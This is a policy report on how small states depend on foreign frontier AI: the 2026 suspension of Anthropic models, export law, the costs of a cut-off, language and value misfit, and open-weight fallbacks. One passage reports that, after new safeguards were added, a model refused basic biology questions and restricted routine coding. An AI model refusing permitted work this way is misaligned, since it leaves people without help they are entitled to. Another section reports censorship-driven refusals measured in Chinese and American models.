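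The administration's stated reason was that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards and use them for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no specific details. Anthropic had seen one narrow workaround, which turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new frontier releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

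Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so customers who lost Fable could switch to an older one the same evening. Few offices can have built much around Fable in three days. The most exposed customers were those whose software moves to the newest model automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out this risk in a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses stopped in the middle of tasks. The episode shows how fast a cut-off can arrive, but it is poor evidence of the damage one can do, because a ministry that had used Fable for a year would have had much more to rebuild.

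Washington eased the controls in stages, starting with US organisations. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft regained access soon afterwards.

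When Fable returned, Anthropic had added safeguards that block some cybersecurity requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. Users complained that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted ordinary coding, and Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding tasks would go to the older model. The company also promised to let federal agencies test future frontier models before release. A bank's security team in Singapore had no part in these talks, and the restored model was somewhat less useful to it than before.

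### The legal basis

The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how the order probably worked. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without a draft rule or public comment. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Under a further rule on "deemed exports", showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, so showing it to a French engineer in San Francisco counts as an export to France.

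Lawyers doubt that export law covers a customer who types questions into a model. It most clearly covers the weights, but these stay on the provider's servers, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign engineers but not a customer in Malta. The regulations also cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. That could justify blocking such answers, but it supports a ban on all foreign use only if the provider's filters don't work, which the two sides disputed.

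Export rules have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests they did not already cover it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) cites an analysis on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog that makes a similar point about Fable, arguing that the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on American servers. On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal powers.

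These legal doubts don't help a small state much. Commerce addressed its letter to Anthropic, so a Maltese ministry that lost access to the model had nothing to appeal. Even an unlawful order can do most of its harm before a judge rules on it. The US government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, long before a court was likely to decide the case.

### Chokepoints

Farrell and Newman, whose work on global networks Woodward and Rogoyski apply to AI, call the political use of such networks "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article in *International Security*. A bank gains most from joining the messaging system that other banks already use, so payments end up passing through a few hubs, although nobody designed them as weapons. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over the hub's operator and the institutions to use that authority. It can then monitor what passes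 through (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012, for example, the payment-messaging network SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with EU sanctions, after heavy American pressure, and Iran had much more trouble getting paid for its oil.

The US government can cut off foreign access to frontier AI because the leading companies are in its jurisdiction and it can act by sending a letter. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* compares American control over the models to China's control over magnets and Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz.

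The comparison with payments has limits because a bank must use the same network as the banks it pays, while a Maltese office gains almost nothing from other offices using the same model. AI is concentrated mainly because frontier models are so expensive to build, which makes it hard to start a rival but doesn't stop users from switching providers.

Farrell and Newman mostly write about coercion, but in June the US government wanted nothing from Malta or Singapore. Iran could in principle get its banks reconnected to SWIFT by changing its nuclear policy, and many of them did return after the 2015 nuclear deal. Singapore was a bystander and could not have ended the June cut-off through concessions, because the dispute was between the US government and an American company. Belize's banks were in a similar position when they lost their correspondent accounts.

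### Country tiers and sanctions

The Biden administration had planned to use the same law more selectively. Its January 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion would have favoured eighteen allies, capped chip exports to most other countries, and banned almost all chip exports to countries under US arms embargoes. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, under export control for the first time.

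The rule covered chips and copies of model weights, so it mattered to countries that wanted to run frontier models on their own territory. It would not have stopped a student in Singapore from using ChatGPT over the internet. The caps would also have had little effect on small buyers. The White House said at the time that orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips would not count towards them, probably more than Trinidad and Tobago would have bought.

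The rule's ranking of countries was more worrying for small states. The eighteen allies included ten EU members but not the other seventeen, among them Malta, so EU membership did not secure equal treatment. Size did not decide a country's rank either, since Ireland and New Zealand, with just over five million people each, made the list and Singapore didn't. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days before that deadline the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

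Sanctions can lead a provider to cut off a single firm. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner that is 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and Teams. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required this, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them. India is a large market with courts that Microsoft can't ignore, and a similar firm in a smaller economy might have waited longer. As happens in correspondent banking, a company facing foreign rules dropped a customer to be safe.

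| | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Nayara Energy, July 2025 | Anthropic order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | US government | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | US government, then Anthropic |
| What buyers stood to lose | chips above a cap, weights of the strongest closed models | email and Teams | Anthropic's two newest models |
| Who was affected | most countries outside the eighteen allies | one company | all customers |
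| Notice | four months | a few days at most | a few hours |
| How it ended | withdrawn before it took effect | restored after about a week | lifted after 18 days |

Only the June order cut off customers around the world who had done nothing to attract attention.

### Reactions in Singapore and elsewhere

Singapore's politicians had discussed the risk before it materialised. The Online Citizen's *Kenneth Tiong warns ESR omits critical frontier AI access risk facing Singapore* (May 2026) reports that Tiong, an opposition MP, criticised a government economic review for leaving out the risk. Tiong drew on Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who expects three forces to limit access: security fears, a shortage of computing power, and the US government's eventual use of access for wider strategic purposes. The White House had already cited the first two when it blocked the expansion of Project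 Glasswing.

After the June order, Tiong asked the government whether Singapore needed continued frontier access, how it would secure that access and, if it didn't need it, how far behind the frontier it could accept being. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), replied on 7 July that frontier models were useful for purposes such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these uses made up a small share of demand, and that capable models were already available for most uses in industry, government and research. The ministry expected export controls and geopolitics to keep shaping access, and said Singapore would work with several providers.

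The reply is realistic about a small state's bargaining power, and the evidence from June supports it, since most users could switch. A government also has good reason to sound calm when it can't change the outcome. But the ministry did not say how much lag it would accept, although falling behind is most dangerous in cybersecurity, one of its own examples. A lag that is acceptable on average across all uses could still leave a hospital's defenders with a worse model than its attackers.

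Lee (2026), in *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, warns that a country can use AI widely and still be vulnerable if its critical services depend on a few foreign models or suppliers. Lee, of the Singapore University of Technology and Design, wants the country to map which critical services rely on which models and prepare a replacement for each. A public-service assistant might use a small local model for routine questions, a frontier model for hard ones and human officers for sensitive decisions. If the frontier model disappeared, the service would slow down or lose some features but keep running. Such a map is a better guide for a ministry than a national average because it identifies the services that would fail.

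Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, said in a 2026 speech on AI safety that when something goes wrong, policymakers may not know how the systems work or even how anyone decided who could use them. That was the case in June. The US government didn't publish its letter, and Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that almost all the public information was second-hand and often came from interested parties.

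Larger countries reacted too, with the French president warning that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point to a Chinese company, Z.ai, that released an open-weight model the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model a day later. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these releases as responses to the order, but only the timing and marketing could have been, since nobody trains and tests a model in a day. They are right that the order gave rivals of American companies a new selling point. Relying on the Chinese rivals carries a similar risk, though, because China proposed its own export controls on AI technology in October.

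### What a cut-off would cost

The direct loss from a cut-off is roughly:

loss (% of GDP) = share of GDP that relies on the model (%) × fraction of that output lost × days without it ÷ 365

Suppose 4% of an economy's output relies on one model. That could be an island where offices such as banks, insurers and ministries produce a fifth of GDP and a fifth of their work needs the model. Suppose also that a quarter of this output stops when the model does. Both numbers are assumptions, and no survey measures either. An 18-day cut-off like the one in June would then cost:

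4% × 0.25 × 18 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.05% of GDP

A full year without the model would cost 1%. The table applies the formula under different assumptions to the invented island from earlier sections, which has a GDP of $10 billion.

| Case | GDP relying on the model | Output lost | Days | Loss, % of GDP | Loss, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As long as June 2026 | 4% | 25% | 18 | 0.05 | 4.9 |
| The same, with an older model standing in | 4% | 5% | 18 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
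| Replacement takes three months | 4% | 25% | 90 | 0.25 | 25 |
| No replacement for a year | 4% | 25% | 365 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Heavier reliance, no replacement for a year | 10% | 25% | 365 | 2.50 | 250 |

An 18-day loss of 0.05% is mild, a quarter of the 0.2 points the IMF took off its growth forecast for the Pacific islands during the 2026 fuel shock. Even a full year without a replacement would cost the island far less than the 2020 border closures cost Fiji, whose economy shrank by 15.7%.

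The first row probably overstates what happened in June. Customers could use Opus 4.8 or a rival's model, so the second row is closer to the truth. The 4% is almost certainly too high for a model that had been on sale for three days. Some of the lost work would also be done later. An insurer that can't process claims for two weeks can catch up with some overtime, and only the overtime is a real cost.

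The formula may underestimate the harm from longer cut-offs. It leaves out businesses that don't use the model but need the offices that do, such as a builder waiting for a bank to approve a loan. It also leaves out a successful cyberattack on a poorly defended ministry, which could cost more than everything in the table. It doesn't count late benefit payments to households, because they aren't lost output. The share of GDP relying on one model will probably rise, and the loss rises in proportion.

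The table also doesn't show how the loss is distributed among firms. If the $4.9 million loss fell on ten exporters with annual sales of $10 million each, each would lose nearly 5% of a year's sales in under three weeks. In June, their American competitors lost access to the models too. If a future order cut off only foreign users, those competitors could keep working and take the exporters' customers.

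### Aberration or pattern

The June restriction ended quickly, which is the best evidence that it was an aberration. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while other companies sold models with similar abilities. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) says that controls on software and data have generally been much less effective than controls on physical goods. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the software spread anyway, companies complained, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the rules.

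The comparison between encryption and a hosted model is limited because anyone could copy an encryption program, while Fable ran only on machines that its provider controlled or approved, and the June order stopped its use completely. The order was hard to sustain because it harmed the American AI industry. Rozenshtein thought from the start that the government wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could weaken confidence in American AI as a whole.

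The order may also have had causes specific to Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Froman lists this feud as one of several competing explanations. Another is a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without permission. If the feud was the main cause, customers of other American providers face less risk. But they would still depend on their provider staying on good terms with the president, which Malta's government, for example, can neither predict nor influence.

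Several events before and after June look like a pattern. In April, the White House blocked the expansion of Project Glasswing. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, and OpenAI released it more widely only in July. An article in Tech Policy Press calls the result a de facto licensing regime, although the system is formally voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June created a framework under which companies could give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and Compliance Week notes that the order did not authorise mandatory licences. Ten days later, the Commerce Department acted without using that framework.

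Hoefer explains how single decisions can harden into a rule. A government can restrict a model because it gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, or because it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence, that other models could find the same flaws, works only under the first test. Officials applying that test must know what every other model in the world can do, while the second requires them to examine only one model. The second test is therefore much easier to administer, and Hoefer thinks this pulls agencies towards it whether or not it is the right one. Nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive. Hoefer also gives the case for acting early, which is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

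James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks the June ban exaggerated the danger, and expects more false alarms because American debate about AI is so anxious. The US has also kept tightening its controls on computing power. In November the Commerce Department added licence requirements for five countries, most of them in Southeast Asia, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. It also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

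Another sudden recall of a model already on sale seems fairly unlikely, because recalls hurt Washington's own interests and providers now show their models to the US government before release. Delays look much more likely, and foreign customers may regularly get the strongest models weeks or months after approved American organisations, especially for cybersecurity. These delays would barely affect a teacher in Jamaica but would matter a great deal to the people defending Singapore's banks.

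A small state should worry more about a rare long cut-off than about frequent short ones. On the assumptions above, an 18-day cut-off each year would cost the island about $5 million. A 5% yearly chance of losing the model for a whole year has the same average cost, but the full $100 million loss would fall in one year. Short worldwide cut-offs are also the easiest to recover from, because everyone wants them to end.

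A long cut-off would probably have to be selective. In June Anthropic disabled its models for Americans as well as foreigners only because it couldn't tell them apart. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check the nationality of AI users. If providers build such checks, the next order could exempt American customers, and far fewer people in Washington would press to end it. The government could then restore access country by country, as the diffusion rule's tiers would have allowed, and the smallest countries would have the least to offer in return for early access.

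## Value misfit: language, law and norms

Value misfit is the gap between how a model behaves and the languages, laws, norms or priorities of the society using it. Even a model that stays cheap and available can serve a small society badly in this way. It may garble a Jamaican caller's words, or quote British benefit rules to a claimant in Malta. The term covers four problems, each with its own causes and tests.

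| Problem | Example | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Worse performance in a small language or dialect | a garbled transcript of Jamaican Patois | the same task in English and in the local language, scored against human work |
| Ignorance of local law and facts | a wrong rule about a Maltese pension | questions with known answers, often written by local people |
| Answers that lean to another society's values | advice about ageing parents that assumes American habits | survey questions, with the model's answers set beside those of residents |
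| Provider rules or state censorship | a refusal to discuss Taiwan | the share of sensitive questions that the model refuses or answers falsely |

A good score on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others, because a model could write flawless Maltese and still get Maltese pension law wrong.

### Creoles and other small languages

English is the official language of Jamaica, Guyana, and Trinidad and Tobago, but most people there also speak a Creole, and many move along a range between it and standard English. These countries may therefore be less well served than their official language suggests. *JamPatoisNLI* (2022) gives one sentence at both ends of the Jamaican range: "I'm eating the food that they gave me" and "Me a nyam di bickle weh dem gi mi."

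Madden, Stone and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*, collected more than 40 hours of hand-transcribed Jamaican songs and tested OpenAI's Whisper speech models on them. The largest Whisper model had a word error rate of 89%, compared with about 5% on standard English. A smaller version that they tuned on 40 hours of the songs got this down to 30%. Their results fit a formula:

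error rate ≈ 158 × (model size)^−0.255 × (hours of recordings)^−0.269

Doubling the recordings therefore cuts errors by about 17%. Reaching a 5% error rate with recordings alone would take nearly 800 times as many, or about 31,000 hours. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and songs are harder to transcribe than speech, but it suggests that the first few dozen hours bring a large gain and that parity with English is far off.

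Transcription may also fail in emergencies, because people under stress tend to shift toward Creole. Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan (2025), in *TRIDENT*, propose that Caribbean emergency services treat an unreliable transcript and a distressed voice as a reason to send the call to a human first. They have not yet tested the design on real emergency calls. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union's *Final Report* (2026) says models do measurably worse on Caribbean English and Creoles but gives no figures.

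Translation tests show that models understand a Creole better than they write it. *GuyLingo* (Clarke, Daynauth and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on Guyanese Creole with chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short letter sequences a translation shares with a human one. GPT-4 scored 51 when translating into English and only 22 when translating into Creole. A much smaller model, trained on roughly 1,700 sentence pairs, scored 33 into Creole. The scores into Creole are probably too low, because writers spell it in several ways and the test accepts only one.

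*The University of Melbourne WMT 2026 CreoleMT Submission* (Merx, Thieberger and Vylomova, 2026) describes a translation model for Tok Pisin (Papua New Guinea), Bislama (Vanuatu) and Solomon Pijin. The model has 3.3 billion parameters, few enough to train it on one graphics chip. On general sentences translated into Tok Pisin, it scored 51.5 on a variant of the chrF translation metric, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 51.9. On transcripts of everyday speech, it scored 47.7 and Gemini scored 41.0.

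Most of the written material in languages such as Tok Pisin is religious, so a model trained on it handles scripture better than conversation. When Merx and colleagues added speech transcripts, including about 10,000 Tok Pisin sentences, the score for translating spoken Tok Pisin into English rose from 36.1 to 53.9.

*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) covers seven tasks in 14 African languages, and every model did better on average in English than in the African languages. At the University of Malta, Micallef and Borg (2025) tested 55 publicly available models on 11 tasks in Maltese. Many did poorly, especially on writing tasks, and smaller models tuned for a particular task often beat them. The most important factor was whether a model's training data included Maltese.

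### Paying more for the same sentence

Models split text into tokens using a vocabulary built largely from English and other common languages, so the same sentence takes more tokens, and costs more, in a rarer language. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, compared translations of the same sentences and found that Sesotho, the main language of Lesotho, needs 1.4 times as many tokens as English with GPT-5's vocabulary. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) reports about 3.1 tokens per word for Maltese, roughly 2.5 times the English rate. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, finds that Tahitian needs at least twice as many tokens as English, and that Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, needs at least ten times as many with the least suitable vocabularies.

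The hypothetical office in the section on prices pays $1,600 a month for GPT-6.2 Astra. If these ratios hold for that model, the same work would cost about $2,240 in Sesotho and $4,000 in Maltese. For fixed tasks, falling prices would offset this surcharge. If the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, an office working in Maltese pays what an English-speaking office paid five to seven months earlier.

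Extra tokens also slow the model's answers and use up its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. GPT-5's context window holds only 72% as much content in Sesotho as in English, and only 14% as much in Amharic, an Ethiopian language. The choice of model can matter more than any discount. Somide found that Amharic needs 7.4 times as many tokens as English with GPT-5's vocabulary, but only 2.5 times as many with the vocabulary of Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model.

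Price lists can mislead buyers because prices are set per token, and models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Serval found that Anthropic's newest models split an English news collection into 84,000 tokens, while most other models produced 52,000 to 54,000. A ministry should therefore compare models by the cost of processing one of its own documents.

### Local law and facts

A model may answer wrongly because it handles the language poorly or because it lacks the relevant knowledge. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) helps separate these problems by testing models on the same questions in English and in African languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10 to 13 points lower in the African languages on two general tests, but only 2.4 points lower on questions about African culture. Its English score on the culture questions was 78.7%, compared with 90% and 94% on the general tests. The tests may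 differ in difficulty, but this gap suggests that better translation would not have supplied the missing knowledge.

In *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole*, Clervilsson and Guo (2026) had native speakers write sentences with a gap, such as one about the dish that Haitian families cook on 1 January. They counted how often models from the French company Mistral filled the gap with an item from a list of Haitian foods, authors, festivals and places. The models sometimes confused French and Haitian place names and often got festivals wrong. Mistral's larger model named Haitian things less often than its medium one, so buying a bigger model does not guarantee local knowledge. Haiti has far more people than most economies considered here, and smaller islands have even less written about them.

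Law is an especially consequential kind of local knowledge. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked models checkable questions about American federal court cases. GPT-4 invented or misstated answers 58% of the time, and Meta's Llama 2 did so 88% of the time. Those models are old and had no search tool, but the questions covered one of the world's best-documented legal systems. A current model that searches the statute book should do much better on Maltese law, if Malta publishes up-to-date law in a form the tool can read.

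### Whose values a model reflects

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries similar questions about religion, family, work and politics since the 1980s. In 2023 Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic put 2,556 questions from that survey and from Pew Research Center polls to their model. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Naming a country in the prompt moved the answers toward those of people there, sometimes through stereotypes, but translating the questions often did not.

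Tao and colleagues (2024) placed five OpenAI models on a map that sorts countries from traditional to secular values and from a concern with survival to self-expression. All five landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models which country to answer for improved the match in 71–81% of countries but not in the rest, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

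*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) used the same map to test newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. It compared the models' estimates of how a population would divide on ten survey items with data from 40 countries, including Singapore and Cyprus. When the prompt named no country, the models' estimates were 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's surveyed position, on a map where the average country is 0.40 from the centre. Naming the country cut the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24, a reduction of 61–71%.

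The remaining errors were uneven, and Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries that the models placed least accurately. The models' picture of a country was also outdated, best matching surveys taken, on average, 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. Adding the year to the question made almost no difference.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller gains. The study put 101 survey questions to four models in seven languages, for 13 combinations of language and country. Asking a model to predict how a person from the country would answer closed 6–21% of the gap between its answers and the survey results. Telling it only where the user came from closed at most 10%. Asking in the local language did almost nothing for three models and widened the gap by 11% for Alibaba's.

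Much of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring. Wedgwood and colleagues compared one answer with the whole spread of survey answers. If 62% of people agree with a statement, a model that answers "agree" is still 38 points off, even though that is the best single answer. Daryani and colleagues avoided this by asking for the full split.

Even so, Wedgwood and colleagues' weaker prompts are closer to daily use, since a Maltese student who asks a chatbot for advice, perhaps in Maltese, doesn't ask it to forecast a survey. A government can name the country in its assistant's standing instructions, which should help. But the gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, and smallest on trust in institutions and democracy, where a government assistant probably needs to be most careful.

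Matching the survey perfectly isn't obviously a good goal either, because people in a society hold different values. Malta bans abortion in nearly all cases, and Maltese people disagree about whether it should. A model tuned to the majority view would misrepresent everyone else, and if its data is several years old, it might not even represent the majority. A public-service assistant can avoid most of these problems by stating the law accurately and leaving out opinion.

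### Provider rules and state censorship

Developers also decide what their models won't discuss, and some governments impose limits of their own. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public services there to uphold "core socialist values". In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) repeatedly asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their responses were shorter and contained more errors. The difference persisted when the questions were in English.

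CAISI, a US government testing centre, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading official Chinese narratives as American models did. The US government has an interest in that finding, but the finding is consistent with the academic test. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic. Buyers should therefore run such tests in the languages they use.

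Political rules imposed on a model may also affect its ordinary work. In November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time, and 27% of the time when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike could not establish why the rate rose.

How much this matters to a small state depends on the task. A translation office in Vanuatu will rarely deal with a forbidden subject. But Palau has diplomatic relations with Taiwan, so an AI assistant in its foreign ministry that called Taiwan a Chinese province would contradict the state's policy.

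American models also have rules about what they answer. In Wedgwood and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused or hedged on 14–21% of the survey questions, depending on the prompt, compared with 7–8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1–4% for Alibaba's Qwen model. Chinese censorship seems to target particular subjects, while some American models avoid giving opinions more generally. Users can tell when a model refuses to answer, but not when it confidently gives a false answer.

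### Which misfits do harm

A wrong benefits decision harms people by depriving them of money the law owes them. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme calculated debts as if people on benefits had earned their yearly income evenly through the year. The government used these calculations to unlawfully demand about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The scheme used no language model and no foreign supplier was to blame, so a state can create a system that conflicts with its own law without foreign AI. A foreign model makes such errors harder to find if nobody in the ministry can inspect how it reached a decision.

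Weak performance in a dialect can cause the same harm without showing up in the model's average error rate. Suppose a ministry handles 20,000 claims a year, 15,000 in English and 5,000 in Creole, and its model misreads 2% of the English claims and 10% of the Creole ones.

| | Claims | Error rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15,000 | 2% | 300 |
| Creole | 5,000 | 10% | 500 |
| All | 20,000 | 4% | 800 |

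Creole speakers file a quarter of the claims but suffer more than 60% of the errors, though the overall error rate of 4% may look acceptable. The ministry would see this disparity only through separate tests for each language, which it can require in the contract.

A shift in opinion is much harder to establish. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI writing assistant set to favour one side. The assistant changed what people wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards. In a smaller experiment, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave AI writing suggestions to 118 people in India and the United States, and the Indian participants' writing became more American in style.

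These experiments show that the mechanism exists, but they measured effects over only one session, and Jakesch's assistant was built to argue for one side, unlike an ordinary chatbot. No one has shown that a foreign model has changed a small country's values. This would be hard to show because Jamaicans and Maltese people already watch foreign television and use foreign social media. It is also unclear when a change counts as harm. A teenager who picks up a more liberal view of marriage from a chatbot may be glad of it, even if her parents object.

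On this evidence, the first priorities for a government with little money are language and law, followed by censorship where it affects the state's own business, and then average opinions.

### Remedies and their results

Iceland, which has fewer than 400,000 people, persuaded OpenAI to help with Icelandic. While the company was developing GPT-4, it worked with Iceland's government and Miðeind, a local language-technology firm, and about 40 volunteers rated the model's Icelandic answers. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report, GPT-4 scored 76.5% in Icelandic on a machine-translated knowledge test and 85.5% in English, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 70.1% in English. OpenAI published no Icelandic score from before the volunteers' work, so outsiders can't tell how much they contributed. The arrangement also depended on OpenAI's goodwill, which other small states can't count on.

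Singapore has funded its own models through AI Singapore, a government-backed programme that released the first SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages in 2023 after training them from scratch. Later versions adapt open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. In November 2025 the version built on Alibaba's Qwen ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a test of Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore also runs SEA-HELM, so an independent test would be better evidence. A model adapted from a Chinese one may also keep its political rules, and checking for them would require a separate test.

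Switzerland trained Apertus from scratch with public money and released it in 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The training text covered more than 1,800 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. The developers report that the larger version beats Meta's Llama 3.3 of the same size at translating between German and Romansh, a language with fewer than 100,000 speakers. That fits the canton of Ticino's good results with confidential documents. In general knowledge and reasoning, Apertus is far behind frontier models.

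Adapting an existing model is cheaper than training a new one and can greatly improve performance in the languages it covers. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) describes open models trained further on African text. The version based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 56.9 when translating Sesotho into English, up from 30.8 for the original. For Tswana, the main language of Botswana, the score rose from 29.3 to 48.6. But scores fell slightly for Ewe and Wolof, probably because the added text didn't cover them. A small state can't rely on a regional model unless its own language is in the training data.

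The data need not be expensive. Merx and colleagues added up to 16,000 Gemini-generated English–Tok Pisin sentence pairs, and the first 1,500 produced more than half of the total gain. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 310 hours of Māori speech from about 2,500 people in ten days. It then built a speech recogniser that was 86% accurate.

A government has to decide who may use recordings of its country's languages. Publishing them lets every provider improve its models, so the country keeps the benefit if it changes supplier. The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media kept control of its data because it didn't want foreign companies to sell the language back to the people who speak it.

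## Open models as a fallback

The open-weight models that small states adapt to their own languages can also serve as backups if a hosted model becomes unavailable. Once a ministry has copied the weights onto machines it controls, no company or government can switch the model off, raise its price or replace it with a version that behaves differently. An office that tunes the model on its own records also keeps that work as long as it has a machine to run it.

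A downloaded model does not improve, though, and its developer has no obligation to fix it, provide support or release a newer version. A ministry that downloaded the best open model today and kept it for two years would be more than two years behind the frontier. The model's answers would not reflect laws passed in the meantime unless staff connected it to a search tool. UNDP notes that an organisation running its own model must also handle security, maintenance and upgrades, and that finding people to do this is often harder than getting the technology.

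Many companies rent out open-weight models over the internet. Competition among these hosts keeps prices down, and a customer whose host fails can move to another that runs the same model. But a government can shut down a host as easily as a frontier AI provider, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing the weights locally, with enough compute to run them.

### How far open models trail

At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models took to match closed models' scores. The lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI found a four-month lag, which is about the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

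Open models lag further behind on some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a visual reasoning test that involves working out furniture assembly from photos, and six to seven months on computer security. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

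*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle a ministry's own files.

Buyers mostly want to know which jobs an open model can't finish. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research group that measures the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed models, whose maximum task length doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). Mozilla concludes that either kind of model is adequate for tasks under eight hours.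 A 50% success rate is far too low for benefits decisions, but most office tasks are much shorter than eight hours, and models are more reliable on short tasks.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a technical summary of the model it released in July 2026, compares the model's scores with those of the leading American models of the time. These scores come from some of the tests closest to government work and from a very hard general exam.

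| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large set of PDF files | 63.3 | 69.9 | 63.2 |
| Spreadsheet work | 34.8 | 34.7 | 32.4 |
| Financial analysis | 54.4 | 56.3 | 53.8 |
| Legal research | 44.2 | 49.5 | 48.1 |
| Very hard exam questions, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |

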